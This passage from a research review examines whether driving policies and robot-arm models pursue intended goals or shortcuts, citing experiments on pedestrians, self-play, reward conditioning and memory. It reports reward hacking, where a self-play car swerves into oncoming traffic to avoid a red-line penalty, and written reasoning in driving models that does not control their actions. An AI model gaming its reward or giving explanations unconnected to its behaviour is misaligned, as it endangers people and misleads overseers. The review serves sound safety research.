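The study also shows how a policy can stay safe without responding to people. DiffusionDrive planned to cover about half the distance that the human did, so it seldom reached the pedestrian. At 8 meters per second, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6 percent of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 9.2 percent when the pedestrian had been edited out of the image. SimLingo planned more than twice the human's distance, and its corresponding rates were 40.5 and 36.6 percent. The distance a policy planned to drive predicted collisions better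 than whether the pedestrian was visible.

### Could any of these policies be pursuing a proxy?

Progress along the route is the most plausible proxy goal, because it accompanies good driving in almost every demonstration. But a policy that competently pursued progress would stop at a blocked road, since a crash gets it no further and the road clears after a minute. The models that drove into the trucks therefore weren't competent at making progress either. PlanT 2.0 looks more persistent because it keeps accelerating after a crash. Falling back on ordinary driving explains this better than a goal does, since the model's training data contain no crashes and accelerating often causes another one.

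In most of these failures, the policies also failed the practical checks for a goal. They didn't find new movements when the usual ones stopped working, and irrelevant changes altered their plans. Shortcuts explain the responses to cones and to the car's own angle, while capability failure better describes the scraped obstacles and SimLingo's driving in real images. Either could explain the pedestrian results. A policy might have learned to rely on its speed instead of looking for people, which would be another case of causal confusion, or it might be unable to work out where a person is going.

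None of the three tests was designed to find a proxy, though. When researchers moved the cheese away from the corner of a maze, the mouse had two places to go, and reaching either would show skill. Erasing a pedestrian or blocking a road does not give a driving policy a second outcome to pursue. A car seeking the painted stop line, for example, could drive all 100 pairs of routes without anyone noticing the proxy. So the tests give good evidence of shortcuts but only weak evidence that driving policies lack proxies. They also mostly cover policies that began by imitating recorded drives. Policies trained by self-play, which learn by driving among copies of themselves, may behave differently.

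### Does pretraining on language help?

Fail2Drive provides little evidence that pretraining on images and text helps driving policies cope with unfamiliar scenes, even though that pretraining covers things like crocodiles and hay bales. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, meaning a policy built on a network pretrained this way. It lost 23.1 percent of its combined score on the changed routes, while TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, which lack this pretraining, lost 16.5 and 15.1 percent. Orion, another language-based model, lost only 7.7 percent, but its score was much lower to begin with. These models also differ in their sensors and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

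In the pedestrian study, the three language-based policies also gained no more from seeing the pedestrian than the other three did. Alpamayo-1.5, one of the language-based policies, was the steadiest of the six when a pedestrian required no reaction.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested ten driving models and three general models on 7,285 questions about the causes of a car's behavior, such as whether it would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best general model answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. Four of the driving models share a language backbone with one of the general models, and they scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than their general counterparts. Training for driving therefore seems to have damaged an ability that the networks already had. Part of the measured loss may be an artifact, because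 the researchers counted any answer that their software couldn't read as wrong.

Across all 13 models, how well a model answered these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how accurately it predicted the car's path. UniDrive-VLA predicted paths most accurately but ranked seventh on the questions. A model's answers can evidently contain useful knowledge about causes that doesn't affect its driving.

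### Does the written reasoning control the car?

Many language-based policies write a reason before they plan a path, such as "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the path depends on this text. The researchers kept the images the same and changed the text to recommend a different action, for example by stating that the way ahead was clear. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to account for sensitivity to wording.

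In the four models tested, the largest average effect of altering the text was 19.5 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler mattered more than changing what it recommended. This weakens the case for treating the text as an explanation of the driving, but it doesn't necessarily mean the driving is bad. If a pedestrian is in plain view and someone inserts a false statement that the road is clear, a good policy should ignore the statement.

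The researchers also compared the direction stated in the models' own unedited text with the path that followed. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is about chance. The measure may explain part of this, since a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing its stated decision had little effect on its path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how this could happen in some designs. In these, the text and the path both come from the same visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text, so the text can accurately describe a decision without having caused it.

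Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested whether training a model to write about causes makes it respond to them. They trained five small vision-language models on videos of accidents to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. One version of each model first wrote what would have prevented the accident, and the other chose directly. In the footage before the collision, the researchers then hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a patch of background.

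People changed their decisions most when the cause was hidden, while the models changed theirs about as often when an irrelevant object or background was hidden instead. In the version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that wrote about causes, the decision changed in 52 percent of cases when the cause was hidden, 55 percent for an irrelevant object and 52 percent for background. Without the written reasoning, all three figures were about 46 percent, so the reasoning made decisions less stable without making them depend more on the cause.

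It did make the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose to stop in 46 percent of the cases that called for it, up from 22 percent, but it also chose to stop or slow down in 69 percent of ordinary videos without an accident, up from 25 percent. On a test made up of accidents, this general shift toward braking could look like a better understanding of danger. Further training by reinforcement learning didn't remove the shift. These models had 1 to 7 billion parameters and chose among three actions, so larger driving systems may behave differently. But the experiment shows why a fluent description of a hazard is poor evidence that a policy has the goal of avoiding it. Fail2Drive provides a simpler example, in which SimLingo's text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there while it drove into people walking on the road.

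### Why crash reports rarely settle the question

Reports of real incidents have the realism that simulators lack, but each describes one drive and seldom includes a matching drive with one thing changed. Sometimes it isn't clear whether the policy was driving. After a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a woman, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). In two other fatal crashes, Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on, and the company redacted the reasons, according to Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026).

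A better-documented case comes from a preliminary US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that had stopped to load students. Judging from this alone, the car could have failed to recognize the bus, followed a misleading cue, or prioritized its own progress.

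But the investigation found that the car had stopped for the bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). After other vehicles went past, the system asked a remote human operator whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Waymo had said a software issue contributed to earlier incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then proceeded. Similar behavior therefore had at least two different causes, and only the record of the exchange with the operator distinguished them.

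Even that record leaves the policy's role unclear. The passing vehicles prompted the question, but they may have been either a misleading cue or a sensible reason to ask for help. To find out, investigators would have to repeat the approach with the same bus, first without passing traffic and then with passing traffic and an operator who answers correctly.

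## What do driving policies trained by reward pursue?

In self-play driving, one network controls every car in a simulator, so each car practices among copies of itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network using rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The network doesn't train on recordings of human drivers, so it can't learn from them to repeat an expert's last action. If it learns a shortcut or a proxy, that probably comes from the reward, the simulator or the other cars.

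Researchers at Apple applied this approach at an unusually large scale with a simulator called Gigaflow. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports training a policy on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years of experience, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Every road user started at a random place on one of eight maps, which the software stretched and mirrored for variety, and had to reach a random destination. The network received a list of nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, along with the positions and speeds of other road users, but not their destinations. It received no camera images.

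### Detours that nobody demonstrated

The cars learned to take turns merging where lanes closed, to pass a stopped vehicle, and to circle the block when traffic ruled out a three-point turn. When the researchers put an obstruction 156 meters ahead of a car, the car took another route to the same destination. They also tested how vehicles of different sizes responded to an obstacle, keeping everything else the same. A slender vehicle squeezed past, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn.

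Reaching one destination by such different movements is weaker evidence of goal-like generalization than it looks, because the cars had practiced these things in training. Vehicle size varied at random, and cars regularly had to find a way around accidents and obstructions. The simulator also helped them navigate. A standard route-finding algorithm computed the distance from each lane point to the next waypoint in advance, and the input included these distances. A car could reach most destinations by moving toward points with shorter distances. The detour around the obstruction is harder to explain this way, because distances computed in advance don't account for an obstacle that appears later.

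The policy did very well on benchmarks without training on their recorded drives. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored 93, 99 and 92, compared with 90, 92 and 83 for a hand-designed expert that the researchers ran in the same setup. It also beat the best earlier scores on two benchmarks built from real drives, nuPlan (93.8 against 92.2) and Waymax (99.2 against at most 94.3). In a long test among copies of itself, with every car set to drive safely, it averaged 3 million kilometers between incidents.

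These scores are better evidence of skill than of a goal. The policy trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. In nuPlan and Waymax, the surrounding cars followed variants of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for keeping a safe gap to the car ahead. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92.1 on the same nuPlan test. So a high nuPlan score doesn't require much interaction with other drivers, let alone pursuing an outcome despite obstacles.

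### A dial for each penalty

Gigaflow's designers did not choose a single set of penalties. At the start of each drive, every simulated driver drew its own weights for most parts of the reward, and the network received those weights as input. This is reward conditioning. Leaving aside the parts that stay fixed, a driver with weights c earns

R_c = Σ cₖ · rₖ

where one rₖ might be −1 for a collision and another −1 for crossing a red stop line. The network has to learn whatever driving pays best under the weights it receives, so after training an operator can make it drive cautiously or assertively by changing a few numbers. Drivers cannot see each other's weights. Each one therefore has to cope with neighbors that may run red lights or, occasionally, drive against traffic.

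Distelzweig and colleagues trained a similar network and changed one input at a time, with the other cars following the rule-based model. Halving the speed limit in the input lowered the average speed from 8.95 to 6.72 meters per second. Removing the penalty for hard braking and sharp turns increased these events from 0.6 to 5.1 per drive. Cutting the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised at-fault collisions only from 3.7 to 4.9 percent of drives. The collision penalty also includes a part that grows with speed and doesn't depend on the weight, so a crash at 10 meters per second still subtracted 1.3 points, down from 4, and ended the drive. Cutting the weight for staying parallel to the lane to about a fiftieth of its value had no clear effect, which the researchers attribute to other parts of the reward already keeping the car aligned.

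In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) looked for the same effect in traffic where every driver had different weights. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 percent of collisions. Because the weights ranged from 0 to 1, about 19 percent of random pairs of cars would include such a car. The weight for leaving the road mattered only at the bottom of its range, and above 0.25 all drivers avoided the edge equally.

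Reward conditioning allows a test similar to the experiment in which rats stopped pressing a lever once they disliked the food it had earned them. A tester can lower the weight on the penalty for running red lights, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the car then becomes more willing to run them to accomplish other things. It does so immediately, without retraining.

The rats, however, had never practiced pressing the lever for food they disliked, whereas the network had practiced with every setting of the reward weights. The network may combine these weights with an estimate of what each action will lead to, or it may have learned different habits for different ranges of weights. The published tests don't distinguish between these possibilities. A more informative test would withhold some combinations of weights during training and then test the network on them.

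The destination is more plausibly a goal set from outside than the reward weights are. If the destination changes, the same network drives somewhere else, by whatever route the traffic allows. The reward weights determine how much risk or discomfort the car accepts on the way. Both points describe behavior within the range that training covered, and they leave open whether the network represents an outcome internally.

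### Around the red line

Sisask and colleagues wanted a policy that they could eventually put in a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of that city with 436 kilometers of lanes. They used most of Gigaflow's reward terms, but their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. They trained two networks, and the one that was better at completing routes was a Transformer trained on 57 years of driving. Its CARLA scores were only 17 to 29, and the researchers watched recordings of its failures to find out why.

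In about 84 percent of the 110 red-light violations examined, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. The training reward penalized a car only for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalizes a car that is past the line but not yet fully inside the intersection when the light changes. Because the same maneuver is a violation under one definition but not the other, these cases are not evidence of a misleading cue or an unintended goal.

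In the remaining 16 percent, or about 18 cases, the car drove around the penalized line. The simulator represented a red light as a colored line across the lane entering the intersection. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car could swing into that lane and run the red light without touching the line. At the settings used in the tests, the penalty for touching the line was 1 point, while a one-second detour against traffic lost only about 0.25 points (about 0.025 per tenth of a second).

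This is reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization, because the reward was misspecified, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct. The same maneuver would have earned the same reward on the training streets. Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for driving through an intersection on red to close the loophole.

The detour is skillful, and "get past without touching the line" describes it better than "obey the light". Still, the car had many chances to learn this maneuver by trial and error. A useful test would be to extend the red line across the whole road. A car that avoids red lines should then stop, while one that has learned to swerve at red lights should still swerve. The loophole doesn't always lead to this behavior. Gigaflow's policy committed almost no red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its lights and penalties worked in much the same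 way. They don't know what made the difference.

### Why these cars hurry

A car at a red light could avoid both penalties by waiting, but waiting delays later rewards and so makes them count for less, an effect that is not in the list of rewards. Training usually multiplies a reward that arrives n steps later by γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1. Gigaflow used γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait lowers the value of everything that follows by about 3 percent, and a one-minute wait by about 18 percent.

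Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this maximization "impatient", and they limited red lights in training to ten seconds so that drivers with a high penalty for running them would never gain by doing so. The policy still waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. They attribute this to the policy being reactive. Its network has no memory, so it responds to a light that has been red for a minute as it would to one that has just changed. A trained reaction thus produced the intended behavior in an unfamiliar situation, where a policy that calculated its discounted return using the light's actual duration might have driven on.

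The effect of discounting is easiest to see with a simple reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave cars 1 point for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. Drives averaged 38 steps of 0.1 seconds each. When the researchers also penalized the network for departing from a policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the average rose to 64 steps. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, the 1 point for arriving is worth 0.68 after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64.

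The cars hurried even though the reward had no term for speed, because faster arrival scored better under the quantity that training maximized. It would therefore be misleading to call the hurrying a proxy that the network picked up by accident. The human data also made the cars keep larger gaps and yield more, and at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent.

### Stop signs and other cars

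The researchers deliberately trained the Tartu policy without a penalty for running stop signs because the map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62 percent, there was no other vehicle at the intersection or none that the car had to yield to. In another 24 percent, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

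This pattern suggests that the policy responds to traffic rather than signs, and Sisask and colleagues tested that more directly. They built 63 scenes in which two cars, one on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road, would collide if neither changed speed. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 percent of scenes, contrary to the rule. Removing the stop lines from the network's input changed which car yielded in only one scene.

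This way of negotiating an intersection works when every driver is a copy of the same network, because the cars don't need to know who has priority by law as long as they somehow settle who goes first. It becomes dangerous when a human on the main road expects a car on the side road to wait. The policy failed to learn a convention that the reward never required, and that failure isn't evidence that it was pursuing something other than safe passage.

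Tests at pedestrian crossings gave similar results. When a pedestrian stood waiting at the roadside, the car stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian walked across, it stopped in only 14 percent, passed behind the person in 71 percent, and drove across in front of them in 15 percent. The training included pedestrians but no reward for letting them cross. The car evidently takes account of where people are moving. Most of the imitation-trained policies did not do this in the edited photographs, but they had to work from images, while this car received exact positions. Avoiding contact explains the car's behavior better than letting pedestrians cross does.

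### Among unfamiliar drivers

A policy trained only with copies of itself may come to rely on how those copies behave. To test this, Distelzweig and colleagues trained a driving policy by self-play for 100 billion steps, with rewards only for reaching the destination and avoiding collisions and the road edge. They then changed what controlled the other cars in 1,000 especially difficult traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real drives.

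| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Rule-based model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Network trained to imitate humans | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Replayed human drives | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The last row overstates the danger to real people, because replayed cars follow their recorded paths and can't brake to avoid a collision. Even with traffic that could react, the policy had at least eight times as many at-fault collisions as it did with self-play traffic. Throughout training, the collision rate with rule-based traffic stayed about ten times the rate with self-play traffic and showed no steady improvement. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping widened the gap.

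This dependence on familiar partners also appears without self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars among replayed human drivers. These cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of drives among replayed humans, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of drives among copies of themselves. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training a single car in mixed traffic and finds no consistent advantage for either.

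Variety among the other drivers may matter more than the number of training steps. Distelzweig and colleagues think reward conditioning makes Gigaflow's policy robust because it exposes the policy to different kinds of drivers during training. However, their own conditioned network caused collisions in 3.7 percent of difficult scenes with rule-based traffic at its normal setting, only slightly less than the unconditioned network's 4.0 percent. Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps and may have needed both the varied drivers and the longer training. Its variety is also limited, because all its road users share the same basic dynamics and the same way of generating destinations (*SHRED*, 2026).

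### Goals or practiced reactions?

Collisions with unfamiliar drivers don't settle whether the policy has a goal, because a car that aims to arrive safely could also crash if it lacks the skill to predict what another driver will do. The Tartu policy's behavior when it gets stuck is better evidence. In some CARLA drives, it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another approached, both cars braked, and then neither moved. A policy that persisted toward its destination would have backed up or pulled in again. In other drives, stopped vehicles blocked the turn toward the next waypoint, and the car returned to the main road and left its route. Gigaflow's policy found another way when its road was blocked, so persistence may depend on scale or on more practice with obstructions.

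Practice explains some of the flexibility. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a camera-based policy that start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while the one trained by imitation drifts off. Self-play cars are often near the edge during training, but human drivers in the recordings rarely are, so only the self-play version had much practice at this purposeful-looking recovery.

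Sisask and colleagues' policy generalized less well when they moved it to CARLA, a simulator where steering and acceleration respond differently. It made no meaningful progress until they randomly varied the strength of both during training. Without that variation, it steered too much or too little and did not correct itself. One practical test for a goal is whether the behavior persists when the vehicle responds differently, and the policy passed only after training on similar changes.

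The evidence, especially from Gigaflow, supports the view that these policies generalize as if they had goals across the destinations, vehicle sizes, blockages and driving styles that varied in training. It gives much less reason to expect this beyond those variations. "Well-tuned reactions" is a fair description of the Tartu policy, but describing Gigaflow that way would take a long list of reactions, and the shorter description "it drives to the destination" predicts more of its behavior.

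None of these studies separated the destination from what normally accompanies it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. The distances in Gigaflow's input would make this easy. An experimenter could alter them so that they decrease along a road leading away from the destination, while leaving the destination's true position in the input. If the car followed the altered distances to the wrong place, changing lanes and passing stopped traffic on the way, it would be pursuing a proxy.

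## Do robot arms pursue the outcome or replay a learned movement?

Many robot arms receive the intended outcome as a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel". Testers can therefore separate the outcome from whatever normally accompanies it, which none of the self-play driving studies did. They can change the instruction or move the spoon, leaving everything else the same, and see whether the arm changes its movements to match.

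### A broad base and narrow recordings

Most policies that take such instructions are vision-language-action models. Like the language-based driving models, they are built on a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Engineers train this network further, mainly by imitation, on recordings of robots doing tasks. At each step the policy receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. It outputs an "action chunk", a short sequence of movement commands.

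A well-known example is π0.5, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe in *π0.5*. (The company Physical Intelligence names its models π0, π0.5 and so on.) Given an instruction ℓ such as "put away the dishes" and an observation o, the model first writes a subtask m, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the action chunk a:

π(a, m | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, m) · π(m | o, ℓ)

The overall instruction therefore affects the movement only through the subtask. A smaller attached network, the action expert, generates the movement commands.

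The web data are broad, but robot recordings are expensive and tend to repeat the same few scenes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes from many datasets that different laboratories made with their own robots, rooms and cameras. Within each dataset, the images and instructions vary far less than in datasets for training image and language models, and the images from different datasets hardly overlap.

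### A can instead of a spoon

In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the training datasets. All three instead tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different dataset.

The researchers then produced a similar failure on a real arm. They trained π0 further on two sets of recordings, one of a first task filmed from angle A and one of a second task filmed from angle B. When they requested the second task while filming from angle A, the arm did the first. The model had learned to associate the camera angle with the task and ignore the instruction.

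Such a connection can arise even if each dataset on its own is well balanced. Let u be something that matters for the task, such as which object to pick up, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera angle. Suppose two equally large datasets have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v are independent within each dataset. The link between them in the combined data is

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

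H is entropy, a measure of variety. For n equally common values, it is log₂ n bits. I is the information that u and v give about each other, and C is the total entropy of u and v within the two datasets. Ī is 1 when the camera angle completely determines the task and 0 when the two are independent.

If each dataset has two equally common objects and two equally common camera angles, each of the four entropies is 1 bit, so C = 4 and Ī = 0.5. With eight objects and eight angles, each entropy is 3 bits, so C = 12 and Ī = 0.25. With one object and one angle per dataset, as in the experiment on the real arm, C = 0 and Ī = 1.

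More variety within each dataset weakens the link between camera angle and object but can't remove it, because each camera angle still appears in only one dataset. Overlap between the datasets works better. If half the recordings from each angle show the same third object, the normalized mutual information between angle and object (Ī) falls from 1 to 0.4.

Xing and colleagues tried this on the real arm by adding recordings of a third object from both angles. When they swapped the original angles and tasks, success rose from 20 to 75 percent, and the arm no longer did the wrong task. Software that redrew each image from the other camera's position raised success to 55 percent without new recordings.

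They also ran controlled experiments in simulation, varying the camera angles and object positions in two datasets. All three policies tested, including the pretrained π0, relied less on the camera angle when each dataset covered a wider range of angles or the two ranges were closer together. As the data improved, the policies first stopped doing the wrong task and only later began to succeed at the right one. But more variety can also reduce success. When the researchers increased the number of angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, one policy's success with swapped angles fell to zero, because the extra angles had created more cues that identified the task.

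These experiments used a handful of tasks, and they don't identify which cue led the three large policies to the can.

### Why training barely penalizes ignoring the instruction

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, calculate how much a policy loses in training if it ignores language. A recording contains many images but usually only one instruction, and the scene often gives that instruction away. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Suppose that the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ, once the image v is known, is at most ε. The instruction can't add more information about the action a than that:

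H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The two terms on the left are the lowest training losses a policy can reach without and with the instruction, respectively. A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore come within ε of the lowest possible loss.

Suppose the scene determines the instruction in 98 of every 100 images, and two instructions are equally likely in the other two. The uncertainty is 1 bit in those two images and zero in the rest, so the average, ε, is 0.02 bits per image. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the training loss by at most 0.02 bits per image. But a policy that ignores it will do the wrong task about half the time in a test that uses only scenes where both instructions are possible.

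Like the theorem about rare distinguishing levels in games, this shows that training can settle on the unintended policy, but not that it must. Xu and colleagues add that a policy without language is simpler, so an action expert starting from random weights will tend to learn it first. To counter this, they train the action expert on images alone and add the instructions afterwards. On the same data, the network can still gain at most ε from language, but by then it has already learned most of what it can from the images.

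In a simulated pick-and-place task with unfamiliar objects, this order of training raised the success rate from 56 to 84 percent. On a real arm, the policy could also follow two instructions given together, such as packing a box and then putting a pepper on a plate. π0.5 nearly always failed at this, typically because it tried to put everything in the box.

### Reaching for something that isn't there

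LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Its tests repeat the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly for people to notice. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes to test whether policies that scored above 90 percent had memorized their movements.

One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where the dressing usually stood. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

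The random-letter test is the weakest of these, because doing the usual task in a familiar scene that has only one is a reasonable guess, whether or not the arm is aiming for the object. Grasping at empty space is much stronger evidence of a memorized movement, and so are the failures when the object was moved. For π0 and another policy, OpenVLA, success dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place, and the arm tended to go to the old location. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

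Across the benchmark, changing the positions or the task reduced success rates to nearly zero. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded 38 percent of the time in one group of tasks after position changes. The policies also had trouble combining tasks they could do separately. One could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both.

Xu and colleagues tested their remedy on the same benchmark. Averaged over position and task changes, the scores were 0 percent for π0, 11 percent for π0.5 and 27 percent for their best version. On the original LIBERO tasks, their method scored 96.1 percent and π0.5 scored 96.9 percent, so the difference barely shows on the standard test. Even 27 percent is low, but some of the remaining failures are of a different kind. In one group of tasks, the arm mostly went for the right object but had trouble avoiding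 obstacles.

### A working grip on the wrong object

An arm that goes to the wrong place may still adjust its movements once it gets there. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 16 LIBERO tasks that each changed one element of a training task, such as the object, the destination or the surrounding scene. π0.5 succeeded in 94 percent of trials on unmodified tasks and 39 percent on the changed ones. Four other policies succeeded in 8.5 to 20.6 percent of trials on the changed tasks.

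The researchers then moved the gripper near the correct object, similar to where it had been at that point in the demonstrations, and let the unmodified π0.5 take over. In eight of the tasks, the grasp success rate rose from 64.5 to 95.8 percent. The policy could evidently grasp the object but often didn't go to it on its own.

To test whether any downward movement would have succeeded after the move, the researchers used their full guidance system, which also corrects the arm later in the task. The system succeeded in 94.5 percent of trials when π0.5 controlled the arm between corrections, but in 38.1 percent when a fixed routine of lowering and closing the gripper replaced the policy's actions. On a real arm, the same system raised success on recombined tasks and unfamiliar objects from 15 to 90 percent.

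π0.5 therefore does more than replay a movement. Near the object, it adapts its movements well enough to complete the grasp, while its choice of object depends heavily on the familiar scene. The maze agents similarly went competently to the wrong object. But the gripper that closed on empty space suggests that an arm may sometimes head for a place rather than an object.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the policy can recover from a disturbance by itself, because Zhang and colleagues used separate software to find the correct object and bring the gripper back to a familiar position. A policy with the goal of grasping that object would have had to do both itself.

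### Counting repetitions or counting seconds

Some tasks require an arm to keep track of what it has already done. Suppose it must put a cube on a target three times and then press a button. The scene looks much the same before the second and third repetitions, so the policy needs a memory. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, tested whether such a memory tracks completed repetitions or only elapsed time.

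The studied policy is built on π0.5 and had the best results of the released policies on RoboMME, a simulated benchmark for robot memory. It stores 32 images, spaced evenly over the episode so far, and labels each with its time. In one task, the arm places a cube up to five times before pressing a button. In another, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times.

The researchers made the arm stop twice for five seconds. Nothing in the scene changed, yet success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes in the first task and from 44 to 10 in the second. In nearly all the failures, the arm pressed the button too early. In the first task, the 16 episodes that required only one repetition all succeeded. Of the 34 that required more, the policy completed 31 without pauses and none with them. Rolling the wrist back and forth for five seconds lowered success as much as standing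 still.

To test whether the pauses disrupted the policy in some other way, such as by leaving the arm in an unusual position, Zhang and An repeated them but kept the images from the pauses out of memory and stopped the time labels from advancing. The arm waited exactly as before, but success returned to within three episodes of its original level, so the failure came from what the memory recorded.

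Next, they removed the pauses and changed only the time labels. When the labels ran 1.5 times too fast, success in the first task fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the arm pressed too early. When the labels ran at half speed, the arm made too many repetitions. The effect was weaker in the second task.

This design separates elapsed time from the number of completed repetitions, which rise together in the demonstrations because people and scripts repeat an action at a steady pace. Elapsed time alone predicted the number of repetitions correctly 89 percent of the time in the first task and 80 percent in the second. A pause or a false time label doesn't change how often the cube has reached the target, so neither should affect a policy that tracks the outcome. A policy that tracks time should stop early when the clock runs fast and late when it runs slow, which is what happened. General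 confusion would not explain why the direction of the error depended on the clock's speed.

A further test ruled out the possibility that the policy treats a pause as one more repetition. If it did, it should stop one repetition short, however long the pauses last. A policy that tracks time should press the button after at most one repetition when there are two 15-second pauses. Zhang and An tested a version they had trained themselves, in episodes that required at least three repetitions. The arm had completed no more than one repetition in 34 of 36 early presses, and in all 29 early presses in a second set of episodes.

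This is a shortcut in deciding when to stop, but the arm still picks up and places the cube competently. Without any memory, π0.5 succeeded in only 18 of the 50 episodes in the first task. Most of the improvement from memory therefore depended on the arm working at its usual pace.

### Which repairs worked

Removing the time labels wasn't enough to fix the problem. Zhang and An trained a policy without them, and the same pauses still cut its success to 21 and 14 of 50. Images from the pause still filled some of the 32 places in memory, and the policy apparently treated those places as progress. Its performance also declined when the researchers inserted blocks of identical images without any pause, and longer blocks lowered it further.

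Other memory designs failed in different ways. When the memory kept the changed parts of images, pauses did less harm than wrist movements, which change the image without advancing the task. Memories that record only completed sub-goals were robust to both in the first task, but they were worse at counting to begin with.

Adding pauses to the training data didn't help either. In the first task, pauses no longer reduced the policy's success, but only because it had become worse at counting even without them. The researchers suspect that the policy had relied on time to count and could no longer do so after training with pauses.

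The better repair changed what the memory stores. Software looked for stretches in which the arm and the scene returned to an earlier state without the arm making or breaking contact with anything, and reduced each stretch to a single image. This recovered at least half of the lost success when applied to an already trained policy, with no retraining. In the second task, when the arm grasped at empty air twice, successes rose from 13 to 43 out of 50.

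This method is weak on counting tasks because a real repetition also returns the cube and the arm to their earlier positions. It sometimes deleted a real repetition and reduced success in episodes without pauses. It also relied on exact information from the simulator, and all the pauses were scripted, so the study doesn't show how often this failure occurs in real use.

### Unfamiliar homes

Tests in real homes give stronger evidence that arms can pursue an outcome. Black and colleagues put robots controlled by π0.5 in three homes that weren't in its training data and told them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each task took about two to five minutes, and the robots succeeded consistently. A memorized path to the sink wouldn't work in a new kitchen, so the policy had to respond to where things were.

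Performance depended in large part on how varied the training locations were. The researchers compared versions trained on recordings from 3 to 104 locations, giving each version the same number of different samples. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes. The tests took place in mock kitchens and bedrooms.

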